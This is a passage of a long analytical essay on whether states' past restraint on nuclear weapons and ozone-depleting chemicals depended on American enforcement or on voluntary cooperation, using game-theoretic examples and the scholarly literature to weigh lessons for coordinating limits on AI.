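# Whether past restraint among states depended on American enforcement or on free cooperation

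## The claim, and what it would take for it to be true

Since 1945 states have refrained from several dangerous or harmful things that they could have done and might have gained from. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could have built them. Almost every government gave up the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. The great powers fought two world wars within thirty years but have not fought a third. Such restraint comes up often in arguments about new dangers, including artificial intelligence (AI), because it seems to show that states can hold back without an authority above them.

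The obvious objection is that for most of this time there was something close to an authority. The United States had far more material power than most other states, and for a while more than any other, and it used this power to set and uphold rules. Political scientists call a state in that position a hegemon. The dispute is over whether American threats and penalties produced the restraint or states kept it up for their own reasons.

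### The argument for a guardian

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

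The default condition has three features. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with one another, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, human motives vary widely: many actors follow self-interest, and a few would wreck civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

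Much of the paper, including its most notorious passage, on universal surveillance, concerns those few individuals. The part about states starts from a different worry, that a new weapon might give a large advantage to whichever side struck first. Better policing at home would not help, because the government itself would have the motive to attack. Nor would it help with a much worse version of global warming, in which each state gains by letting others cut their emissions. For such cases Bostrom thinks civilization needs global governance strong enough to make every state comply. He adds that, under the hypothesis, a single superpower would be enough if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on the others in an emergency.

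A guardian here means an authority that can stop any actor, including the strongest state, from causing catastrophe, and that those it governs cannot remove. This is stricter than Bostrom's condition, which a dominant superpower meets even though nobody restrains it.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on the remedy, which he admits could lead to a captured world government that nobody can replace. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the problem seriously but finds the remedy extreme. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is very unlikely ever to make ruin nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. Anyone who accepts that view needs no guardian and can ignore the historical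 argument. For everyone else, the case for a guardian depends heavily on Bostrom's premise that states cannot solve the hardest coordination problems on their own. His main example is the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger but disarmed only to a limited extent after decades of effort.

### The reply, and the rejoinder

The reply is that states have done better than this premise suggests. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear weapons at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that the forecast failed because the vast majority of governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb.

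People who want limits on AI cite the same record. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a precedent in 2023 testimony to the US Senate. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, lists the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He argues only that governments have done similar things before, to some extent, so a treaty on AI should not seem absurd.

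Someone can cite these precedents without believing in free cooperation, meaning restraint that states keep up from their own interests, reciprocity or norms, without a dominant state's threats, payments or protection. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the weapons treaties in answer to the question *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, but it also insists on monitoring and enforcement. States' ability to agree on limits is an argument against a guardian only if they will also keep to those limits with nobody making them. Bostrom can accept that states can agree on limits, and largely does. He says treaties and anti-proliferation efforts are part of the reason that only nine states have the bomb, and he counts ozone as a success.

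The rejoinder is that past restraint was real but depended on American enforcement. Much of the evidence for this comes from Robichaud's own history. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States renewed its security guarantees to allies that would forgo nuclear weapons. Supplier countries tightened their export rules, and Robichaud thinks these controls worked in part because the threat of sanctions and military force backed them. Hegemonic stability theory makes the more general claim that orderly relations among states need one dominant state to supply and enforce them. But in the same history, the Soviet Union suppressed the nuclear ambitions of its Warsaw Pact allies, and the two superpowers worked in tacit partnership from the mid-1960s. This was certainly enforcement, but it was less clearly the work of a hegemon, since there were two enforcers and they were rivals.

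Three conclusions compete to follow from the rejoinder:

- The record supports a global guardian, because even the incomplete restraint of the past took a dominant power and more dangerous technologies will take a stronger one.
- Limited hegemony is enough, because a partial guardian (a hegemon that restrains many others but not all, and not itself) got the world this far.
- Neither lesson carries over to AI, because in a multipolar world, one with three or more leading powers and none able to dictate to the others, no state can play the part that the United States played.

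Some of the doubt about AI is also technical. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2024) grants that advanced AI, like a bomb, needs a scarce input, specialized chips, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing supply. But it argues that nuclear nonproliferation was much easier, because a sharp line separates civil from military nuclear programmes but not civil from military AI.

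### Three cases of restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dates from 1968. Members that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology. The others promised not to acquire weapons, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a commitment to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an AI treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is partly modeled on the NPT. According to its notes, the NPT entered into force in 1970, became permanent in 1995 and has 191 parties.

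The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits governments to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, along with other chemicals that break down ozone. Scher puts the market for CFCs at around $10 billion at the time, so the industry that had to give them up was sizable but not enormous.

No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since 1945, although American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. No treaty established this absence of war, and it continued even though the American and Soviet arsenals together peaked at about 70,000 warheads.

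Unlike the other two cases, this peace may owe a lot to luck. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a record of near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the danger was very low throughout. If the pessimists are right, part of what looks like restraint was luck, and neither American power nor free cooperation deserves credit for that part.

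### What "depended on" could mean

Someone who says that restraint depended on American power may mean that the power was necessary, so that without it the restraint would have failed. Or they may mean only that it helped, and that without it the same thing would have come about later, or with more holdouts. For nuclear weapons the difference is largely a matter of number. The useful question is how many more nuclear-armed states there would be if Washington had never applied any pressure. An answer of two or three leaves most of the credit elsewhere, and an answer of twenty leaves very little. (Two or three may be an underestimate of the damage, though, because each new arsenal gives its neighbours a reason to want one.)

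It also matters when restraint depended on American enforcement. A hegemon might have to push a treaty into existence, but the treaty could then be self-enforcing, with every member preferring to keep it because of how the others would respond to a breach. The hegemon could then leave without harm. Or states might sign freely and later need someone to hold them to it. The NPT does not fit either story neatly. Robichaud likens the early treaty to a white picket fence because it had no effective verification, and France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. It became a serious barrier only as suppliers, inspectors and the major powers built on it after 1974. So a finding about what the treaty needed in 1968 doesn't show what it needs now. No comparable treaty exists for AI, so what matters there is whether states can create one without a hegemon, and they might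 be unable to even if they could keep the agreements they already have.

Enforcement means changing what others choose through threats or penalties. Payments and protection are inducements and should be counted separately. The United Nations sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea were penalties. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in exchange for economic and security assistance, which is payment with some promise of protection. America's allies in Europe and Asia have had extended deterrence, or the nuclear umbrella, which is a nuclear power's promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

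Alliance protection is hard to classify. Robichaud describes the alliances as transactional, in that a state which wanted protection had to give up its nuclear ambitions. An ally might abstain because protection makes it feel safe, or because Washington has threatened to withdraw that protection, and only in the second case is it responding to a threat. The distinction is awkward to apply but hard to do without, since a guardian's defining power is the power to stop people, and a record built mostly on reassurance would provide little evidence about whether stopping people works. Such a record would not show free cooperation either. There is a large middle ground between enforcement and free cooperation, and a fair amount of nuclear history may belong there.

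### When several causes would each have sufficed

Restraint can also depend on several causes together. Suppose a government values having the bomb at 10, on an invented scale, and will build it if anything above zero remains after deductions. The threat of sanctions deducts 6, and an ally's protection deducts another 6 because a protected state has less use for a bomb. With both in place, the value falls to −2 and the government doesn't build. Removing either one raises the value to 4 and the government builds, so each is necessary.

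Now suppose the threat and the ally each deduct 12. The government still abstains, and an outside observer still sees a state with a threat against it, an ally and no bomb. But this time the outcome is overdetermined, meaning that several causes are present and each would have been enough by itself. Neither cause was necessary, because removing one would have changed nothing, but the government would have built the bomb if both had been removed.

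Robichaud treats the main causes of nuclear restraint as mutually reinforcing. Threats and export controls made a bomb riskier and harder to acquire, alliances made it less useful, and he suspects that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these. His account is compatible with either version of the example. Overdetermination weakens the rejoinder, because American power may have been present everywhere but rarely necessary. It weakens the reply equally, because norms and self-interest may never have had to produce restraint on their own, so we can't tell from those cases whether they would have been enough.

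### Threats that leave no trace

American threats may have held back many determined governments, even though studies usually find that economic sanctions fail. The standard data set codes about a third of sanctions as successes, and one critic, Robert Pape, accepts only five cases in the whole collection. These figures are subject to a selection effect. A government that would give in to sanctions has every reason to give in before they start, so the sanctions we observe are mostly the ones that were going to fail.

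Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed can misstate how often the threat of sanctions works. In an invented example, 20 states are tempted to build nuclear weapons, and a hegemon has made it known that it will sanction any that try. Fifteen never start. Five go ahead, the hegemon sanctions all five, and one of them stops. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions sees one success in five cases, or 20%. If the threat deterred all 15 states that never started, the true figure is 16 out of 20, or 80%. But if 10 of those 15 would have abstained anyway, for reasons of cost or conscience, only 10 states needed stopping, and the hegemon stopped 6 of them, or 60%.

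| Quiet states that would have abstained anyway | States that needed stopping | States the hegemon stopped | True success rate | Share of all 16 abstainers that the hegemon explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 | 80% | 16 of 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 6 of 16 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 of 16 |

In general, if *a* of the 16 states that ended up without a bomb would have abstained anyway, the true success rate of threats is (16 − *a*)/(20 − *a*). The visible facts are the same in every row, and nobody can observe *a*. In the middle row, threats work more often than not when a state needs stopping, yet 10 of those 16 states would have abstained without them, so both sides of the argument could accurately cite that case.

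There is evidence that threats of sanctions can work without being carried out. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, reasons that if a target would rather concede than face sanctions, most successes should come when sanctions are only threatened. Testing this required documented threats, which are rare in security disputes because both governments have motives for secrecy and the documents tend to be classified. The standard data set had only 5 cases out of 116 that ended with a threat. Drezner instead studied American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, where the law requires officials to announce their threats. Of 195 cases, 69% ended without sanctions. The United States won significant concessions in 66.7% of those, compared with 41.7% of the cases where it imposed sanctions. The gap was widest on labour standards, where threats alone worked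 in 15 of 26 cases and imposed sanctions worked in none of 7.

These numbers do not transfer to nuclear weapons, where a government may think its survival is at stake. Drezner expects higher stakes to lower the overall success rate without changing the pattern, which is plausible but untested. His count also doesn't show which targets would have changed their policy without any threat, so *a* remains unknown. He notes that the data also omit both successes and failures in which no threat was made. Some states refrain because they foresee sanctions, and sometimes a hegemon considers a threat but drops it because it expects the threat to fail.

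Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, jointly estimated what leads Washington to impose sanctions and what makes them succeed, using American sanctions since 1945. The unmeasured factors behind the two had a correlation of about −0.85, so those that make sanctions more likely also tend to make them fail. Drezner objects that this model leaves out the threat stage and confuses the success of sanctions with how long they last. The objection is fair, but both studies still support the conclusion that imposed sanctions are a poor sample for judging coercion.

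The reason for this is less certain. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, accept that sanctions often work at the threat stage, and test the bargaining theory meant to explain why. The theory predicts that a threat will succeed more often when, for instance, carrying it out would cost the sender little or the sender cares a great deal about the issue. They found no support for such predictions, and concluded that senders and targets seem to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory requires. This is a reason to doubt that the 15 silent states should count as successes of deterrence, because counting them assumes that they foresaw the penalty and held back, and Morgan and Kobayashi looked for that kind of foresight without finding it.

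### Evidence that could tell the accounts apart

Counting the states that showed restraint cannot settle the question, but some evidence can narrow it, such as how restraint varied with dependence on the United States. If American threats caused the restraint, states that relied heavily on American trade, aid or arms should have abstained more often than others, and most of the states that went ahead should have had little to lose. But the states most exposed to American threats were often under American protection, and both explanations predict that such states would abstain. The informative cases are therefore mixed ones, such as a state that traded heavily with the United States but had no alliance with it.

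Archives are another source of evidence. A record of an American threat shows only that Washington tried to enforce restraint. The target government's own papers are stronger evidence because they can show that ministers discussed the threat before deciding, or that they dropped a weapons programme over its cost before any American had raised the subject. A lack of recorded threats is weaker evidence against enforcement than it seems, since Washington did not need to announce a penalty that everyone expected.

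The most direct test comes when the hegemon pulls back by withdrawing troops, letting its guarantee lose credibility, excusing a friendly state's violation or abandoning an agreement. If restraint then collapses, it probably depended on the hegemon. If it holds, the answer depends on whether another power stepped in and on how long restraint lasts, since a weapons programme takes years and a government may wait to see whether the hegemon returns. Restraint that survives a long and genuine withdrawal did not need the hegemon to continue, though it may have needed one to begin.

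## How cooperation arises with a dominant power and without one

Hegemonic stability theory is the best-known reason to expect restraint to fail without a dominant power. It began as an explanation of the Great Depression. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973) that the slump was so deep and long because no country took responsibility for stabilizing the world economy. According to Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, he thought a stabilizer had to keep its own market open to goods that could find no other buyers, make long-term loans when business was bad, and supply emergency credit in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914. In 1929, Kindleberger wrote, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't", and when a big bank failed in Vienna in 1931, the panic spread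 to Berlin, London and New York.

Kindleberger argued that a hegemon has to be willing as well as able to maintain the system, since the United States already had by far the largest economy in the 1920s and still let the system fail. He ended the book by calling for international institutions with real authority instead of a hegemon, which he considered the most attractive arrangement and perhaps the least likely.

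### Testing the theory on trade

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, made the idea testable against the historical record by predicting that trade would open while a hegemon was rising and close as it declined.

Krasner assumes that governments want income, growth, social stability and political power. Open trade raises income everywhere, but it also exposes workers to foreign competition and makes a country vulnerable to any partner that threatens to cut it off. A very large and advanced economy has the least to fear from these risks, because trade is a small part of its economic activity and its workers can change industries more easily. So the hegemon will want openness. Small states will probably want it too, because they gain so much from trade. Medium-sized states may not, but the hegemon can offer them access to its market, or it can withhold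 grants and undercut their exports in other countries. Krasner thought military force was an inefficient way to change economic policy and unlikely to be used against states of this size.

He then compared the prediction with six periods.

| Period | Trade | Leading economy | Does the theory fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Opening | Britain, rising | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Closing modestly | Britain, declining | Yes |
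| 1900–1913 | Opening | Britain, still declining | No |
| 1919–1939 | Closing | United States, already ahead | No |
| 1945–1960 | Opening | United States, dominant | Yes |
| 1960 to mid-1970s | Still opening | United States, declining | No |

The theory fits only three of the six periods, which is a poor result for such an influential theory. Even in the first period, which fits, Britain could neither entice nor compel the United States to lower its tariffs, so its system covered only part of the world. Between the wars, American policy makers hardly tried to open up trade, and they raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930. The mismatch in that period therefore probably can't be excused by the smaller American lead, although the American share of world trade was only 26% larger than the next country's, while Britain's lead in the late nineteenth century had been about 100%.

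Krasner's own explanation is that policy lags behind power. Governments change course after a catastrophe, and the new policy then persists because it strengthens the domestic groups that profit from it. Britain's bankers and exporters kept it committed to free trade long after its lead had shrunk, and a century of protection left the United States with industries and congressional committees that were used to tariffs. This is plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to refute. If policy can trail power by decades, two hegemons in 150 years provide few tests of it. The evidence from monetary systems is also mixed. According to Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, a history of the theory, Barry Eichengreen compared the gold standard, the interwar years and the post-war system of fixed exchange rates, and found evidence both for and against a hegemon's importance.

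Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) took the argument well beyond economics. Gilpin argued that the strongest states build the international order to suit themselves. As power shifts, rising states try to rewrite the rules for as long as they expect the gains to exceed the costs. Historically, he thought, new orders have replaced old ones mainly through great wars. This should worry anyone who hopes to rely on a partial guardian, because it implies that the guardian's decline is itself dangerous. However, it is uncertain whether dominance prevents major wars. *Choosing How to Cooperate*, a later study of cooperation among states, calls the association contested, although some quantitative work supports it.

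Gilpin used the word prestige for the reputation for power that usually lets a hegemon get its way without threatening anybody.

### Who pays for order

Kindleberger treated economic stability as a public good, a benefit nobody can be excluded from, so each state is tempted to let others provide it. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) had already explained when anyone will provide such a good. Suppose it costs 10. A state that gains 15 from it will supply it alone, because it still comes out 5 ahead. If no state gains more than 8, none will supply it alone, because even the state that gains most would lose at least 2. This is true even when the states' combined gains are many times the cost.

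*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal 1985) distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. In the benevolent version, which is roughly Kindleberger's, the hegemon gains 15 from a public good, pays the full cost of 10, and tolerates the free riders. In the coercive version, it makes them contribute. If five smaller states each gain 2 from the same good, the hegemon could demand 1.5 from each and threaten any that refuse with a larger penalty. It would collect 7.5 and pay only 2.5 itself, and each small state would still be 0.5 better off than without the good.

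But the hegemon need not stop at 1.5. With a heavier penalty it could demand 3 from each small state, collect 15 for a good that costs 10, and leave each of them worse off by 1. Snidal doubted that smaller states benefit as reliably as the theory assumes. *The lack of a Big Bully* (van Ham, 1992) summarizes the criticism that, if they do not benefit, the theory describes only how a great power exploits weak ones.

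Only the coercive version involves enforcement, so the record of past restraint supports the case for a guardian only if that version is true of a good part of it.

The benevolent version also fits restraint less well than it fits banking crises. A rich country can lend money on everyone's behalf, but it cannot forgo nuclear weapons or stop producing CFCs on behalf of other countries. To supply restraint, a hegemon has to get other governments to act, so even a generous one needs inducements or threats.

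Some of what a hegemon supplies isn't a public good, because countries can be excluded from it. The United States can refuse to defend a country, and trading partners can refuse to trade. Isabelle Grunberg, whose criticisms van Ham also reports, pointed out that the free-trade system has strong instruments for excluding free riders, although the theory treats it as open to all. Roger Smith has claimed that nuclear nonproliferation doesn't fit the theory either. Excludable benefits are a problem for the theory, but they can help sustain an agreement because members can withhold them from cheats and outsiders, as they do in Scott Barrett's model of treaties with trade penalties.

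### A small group in place of a hegemon

Suppose that only three states care about the good, which costs 10, and that each gains 5 from it. None of them would pay for it alone. Together they gain 15, so if they split the cost equally, each pays 3.33 and ends up 1.67 ahead.

The arrangement works if each state pays only on condition that the other two do. A state that stops paying cannot then expect to keep enjoying the good, because the remaining two would have to pay 5 each for a gain of 5 and would have no reason to continue. Its choice is therefore between a net gain of 1.67 and 0. This is Snidal's main objection to hegemonic stability theory, which has to assume that states cannot act collectively in this way. If they can, a hegemon is only one of several possible suppliers. Cohen traces the idea back to Olson and to Thomas Schelling's "k-group", a set of states small enough for each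 one's contribution to depend on the others'.

Small groups have their own weakness, since they rely on every member being needed. If a fourth state also gains 5, any three of the four can supply the good at a profit, so each would prefer to stay out and enjoy it for free. They may still reach a deal, but a threat to stop contributing is less believable than it was with three states. With forty, it would be hard to believe unless a few large states contributed most of what was needed.

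Snidal concluded that a hegemon's decline need not damage cooperation and might even improve it. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agree with the conclusion but call Snidal's own defence of it ill-founded, and offer a different model in which even the hegemon may gain from its decline. That sounds paradoxical, but the numbers above show how it could happen. A hegemon that gains 15 and pays the whole 10 is left with 5. If its gain shrinks to 9 but two partners have grown enough to pay a third of the cost each, it is left with 5.67. (This assumes that the partners do pay. The former hegemon and one of them could now manage without the other, so each partner has some temptation to hold out.)

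When a small group replaces a hegemon, its members may cooperate freely among themselves while still forcing other states to comply. Coe and Vaynman, for instance, describe nonproliferation as collusion between the two superpowers. It would have made little difference to a smaller country that wanted a bomb whether one power was threatening it or two.

### Threats between equals

Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) is the standard account of how two states can keep a bargain when no higher authority enforces it. Each state can hold back or break out, for example by building a new weapon. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both break out, each gets 1. If only one breaks out, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the two states face it only once, both will break out, because each gets more points by doing so whatever the other does (5 rather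 than 3, or 1 rather than 0).

But states usually have to deal with each other again. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year. At 0 it ignores the future, and close to 1 it cares about next year almost as much as this one. Suppose each government holds back until the other breaks out, and then breaks out every year after that. Holding back is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Breaking out brings 5 this year and 1 every year after, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is at least as good when *w* is 0.5 or more. When *w* is 0.8, holding back is worth 15 and breaking out is worth 9. When *w* is 0.3, the values are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the bargain fails.

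A treaty between two such governments would be self-enforcing. Although it would rest entirely on a threat, it counts as free cooperation because no dominant state is making the threat.

How well this works depends on how each side responds to a breach. Under permanent retaliation, a single false alarm ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's computer tournaments, copies the other side's last move. It is more forgiving, but its punishments are milder, so with these payoffs it needs a weight of at least two-thirds.

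Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the victim takes two years to notice, the cheat collects 5 twice before retaliation begins, and permanent retaliation deters cheating only if the weight is at least about 0.71, instead of 0.5. If the victim takes four years, the weight must be at least about 0.84. If breaking out gives a state lasting dominance, so that it gets 5 every year and nobody can punish it, no weight is high enough to deter it. Bostrom's example of a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first is such a case. Axelrod's argument does not cover it, because his players always survive to retaliate.

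### Institutions that outlast their founder

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepts that American power helped to build the main post-war economic institutions, but denies that they must decay along with it. He distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each government's preferred policy already suits the others. Cooperation requires governments to adjust policies that conflict or could conflict. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons is merely in harmony with the NPT. Keohane also thinks that governments can use threats to bring about adjustment. He cites studies of crises and experimental games in which strategies that mixed threats with rewards achieved more than persuasion and good example alone.

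His central claim is that institutions are easier to maintain than to create. Standing rules mean governments don't have to negotiate every issue from scratch, and with shared monitoring they learn sooner who is cheating. In Axelrod's game, detecting cheating sooner allows players to sustain cooperation even if they place less weight on future payoffs.

States can be able to maintain an agreement that they could not have created themselves. In the earlier example, three states each gain 5 from a good that costs 10, leaving a surplus of 5 to share. If negotiating a treaty and setting up inspections would cost them 6, they will not do it. But if a hegemon has already paid for the treaty and inspections, and maintaining them costs only 1, the three states together gain 4 by continuing after the hegemon leaves.

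According to van Ham, Snidal objected that Keohane's appeal to the inertia of existing institutions was ad hoc. This seems too harsh where institutions are hard to create, since governments then have a good reason to keep the ones they have. But the objection is a fair warning about how long those institutions will last. When technology or the balance of power changes so much that the old rules no longer fit, states have to bargain again and face some of the original difficulty of creating an institution.

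A more awkward problem with the history is that Keohane assumed American hegemony had already ended. This was reasonable at the time, because the American share of world output had fallen from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter 25 years later. But much of the fall came from Europe and Japan recovering from the war, and most of the downward trends had levelled off by the end of the 1980s. Susan Strange had argued all along that the lost hegemony was a myth. Cohen reports that Keohane eventually conceded the point to her, and that Krasner also accepted that the American position had stabilized.

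This correction weakens Keohane's evidence more than his theory. If the United States remained dominant, the survival of international institutions cannot show that they would survive without its dominance. The correction also slightly strengthens Krasner's argument, since the continued opening of trade after 1960 is less puzzling if the United States was still dominant.

### Whether good compliance means much

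A separate dispute is about how much states can achieve by treaty without anyone to enforce it. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time, and that penalties have little to do with this. They traced most breaches to vague treaty language or to governments that lacked the money, staff or domestic control to do what they had promised. They favoured clearer rules, more openness and practical help as remedies.

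George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may show only that the treaties required little. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it changes what states would otherwise have done. Governments that know they cannot enforce a deep agreement will tend to sign a shallow one, and then keep it. This selection effect resembles the one in the study of sanctions, but here the missing cases are treaties governments avoided because nobody would have kept them.

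An invented example shows how this could happen. Two countries share a pollutant. For each unit that one of them cuts, the other gains 4. A country that cuts *d* units loses *d*², because each further cut is harder than the last. If both cut by *d*, each gets 4*d* − *d*². A country that cheats gets 4*d* until the other finds out and stops cutting for good, after which both get 0. By the same calculation as in Axelrod's game, neither country gains by cheating if both give the future a weight of at least *d*/4.

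| Cut that the treaty requires | Yearly value of keeping it | Value of cheating for a year | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The best treaty for both countries requires a cut of 2. But if they weight the future at only 0.25, they cannot sustain that treaty, so they sign one that requires a cut of 1 and comply with it perfectly. They make half the cuts that would be best for them, but an observer who looked only at compliance would see a complete success with no outside enforcement. With a credible outside penalty for cheating, they could have agreed on the full cut of 2.

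For past restraint, then, the number of states that have kept a treaty matters less than how many of them gave up something they wanted. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom do not show that the enforcer has to be a hegemon. In the example, the two countries do all the enforcing themselves, and more patience or faster detection would let them cooperate more deeply without outside help.

Chayes and Chayes also make a point that the objection does not refute. The two sides predict that different governments will break treaties. If Downs and his colleagues are right, breaches should cluster where a government has much to gain by cheating, and should become more common as treaties demand more. If Chayes and Chayes are right, breaches should cluster among poor or badly organized governments, including some that would have preferred to comply. Penalties would do little good in those cases. A government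 that cannot afford to keep its promises needs money. Money is an inducement rather than enforcement, but a richer state still has to be willing to provide it.

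## Nuclear restraint under American pressure

The argument that nuclear restraint depended on American power concerns the states that considered acquiring nuclear weapons but did not, rather than the many NPT members that never wanted them. Its supporters usually begin with a forecast.

### How many nuclear states there might have been

There is more than one version of Kennedy's warning. *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), a book by the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons on how Washington built up the nonproliferation regime, opens with one in which he feared there would be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975; there are nine today.

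In Craig, Amadae and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-35* (2024), an exchange about the book, Tom Sauer objects that Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline. Kennedy may have exaggerated for domestic political reasons, and even if he was sincere, Sauer sees no reason to keep judging the regime by his fears. Sauer prefers to rely on facts, noting that five or six states had nuclear weapons before the treaty and four or five more have acquired them since. He argues that if every addition is a problem, the regime has failed.

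Sauer is right about the forecast, but his own baseline is no better. He compares the actual number of new nuclear states with zero, which is not a plausible guess at how many there would have been without the treaty or American pressure. Gibbons replies that more than 30 states pursued nuclear weapons in some capacity, and only nine have them today. This is a better starting point, because it means more than 20 governments took at least a first step and then stopped or turned back. The count is still imprecise because, as the historian Francis Gavin (2019) points out in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, being nuclear is a matter of degree, and many states have stopped somewhere between idle interest and a working arsenal.

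A CIA memorandum of May 1957, quoted by Matthew Fuhrmann in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), is more useful than Kennedy's forecast because it named countries. The agency expected France to start a weapons programme within about a year, Sweden to follow around 1961, and China to try within a decade. It thought Japan would probably do the same and Israel might eventually follow. It considered it "almost certain" that West Germany would go ahead if France did so alone.

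France, China and Israel built nuclear weapons, while Sweden, Japan and West Germany did not. Japan and West Germany relied on the United States for their defence, which is roughly what one would expect if American power explained the restraint. But three countries are very few, and Sweden, which was neutral, does not fit.

### Pressure on friends as well as enemies

*Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin 2015) makes the broadest version of the argument. Gavin argues that since the beginning of the nuclear age the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, using treaties, norms, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action. He treats these policies, which people rarely see as connected, as a single strategy because they all served to protect the United States from nuclear attack and to preserve its freedom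 of action.

The second aim helps explain why Washington applied the strategy to allies. A nuclear-armed enemy can deter American intervention, but a nuclear-armed ally can also cause problems by ignoring American advice or starting a crisis that draws in the United States.

Gavin says that this strategy accounts for puzzles that neither of the usual descriptions of American policy can explain, whether containment (the effort to limit Soviet power) or openness (the effort to build an open world order). West Germany is probably the clearest example. Washington opposed a West German bomb and negotiated with Moscow over a treaty that would rule it out. If containment had been the overriding aim, Washington should have welcomed the bomb as an easy way to strengthen the West. Openness doesn't explain the opposition either, because it gives no obvious reason to threaten a major trading partner.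 *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) raises a similar objection to the leading theory of nuclear politics, the nuclear-revolution school, which holds that hardly any political objective is worth a nuclear war. If so, a few more arsenals in friendly states should not have worried Washington much, but they did.

Sanctions and military action are the only tools on Gavin's list that are plainly enforcement. Security guarantees are inducements, and states may join a treaty for many reasons. His account is therefore stronger evidence for the effect of American power in general than for the effect of American threats.

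The American effort also varied a good deal from one president to the next. *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), reviewed in *Roundtable XI-9*, is by Nicholas Miller, a political scientist who has done much of the research on this question. Miller shows that President Eisenhower thought further proliferation was inevitable, and that the US government seriously considered letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. He dates the change in policy to China's first nuclear test in 1964, which made officials fear that each new nuclear state would prompt others to follow. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes his finding that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia began moving toward a bomb after that test, and that American efforts were important in stopping all of them except India.

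Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers, thinks the shift began earlier, under Kennedy, and that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. If the United States had let its allies acquire nuclear weapons, he argues, the Soviet Union would have let its own allies do the same. Neither side would have gained much, and both would have lost influence over their allies. On this view, the United States could not have limited the spread of nuclear weapons alone.

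Sauer also lists cases in which Washington barely tried to prevent proliferation. In 1969, according to the historian Avner Cohen, President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would not test a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the NPT. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help and eased its pressure there. By Sauer's count, the United States was unable or unwilling to prevent seven of the nine other successful weapons programmes, including that of South Africa, which later abandoned it. These cases count more against the idea that Washington treated friend and foe alike than against the idea that American pressure worked, because in Israel and Pakistan Washington had largely stopped applying it.

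### The threat of sanctions

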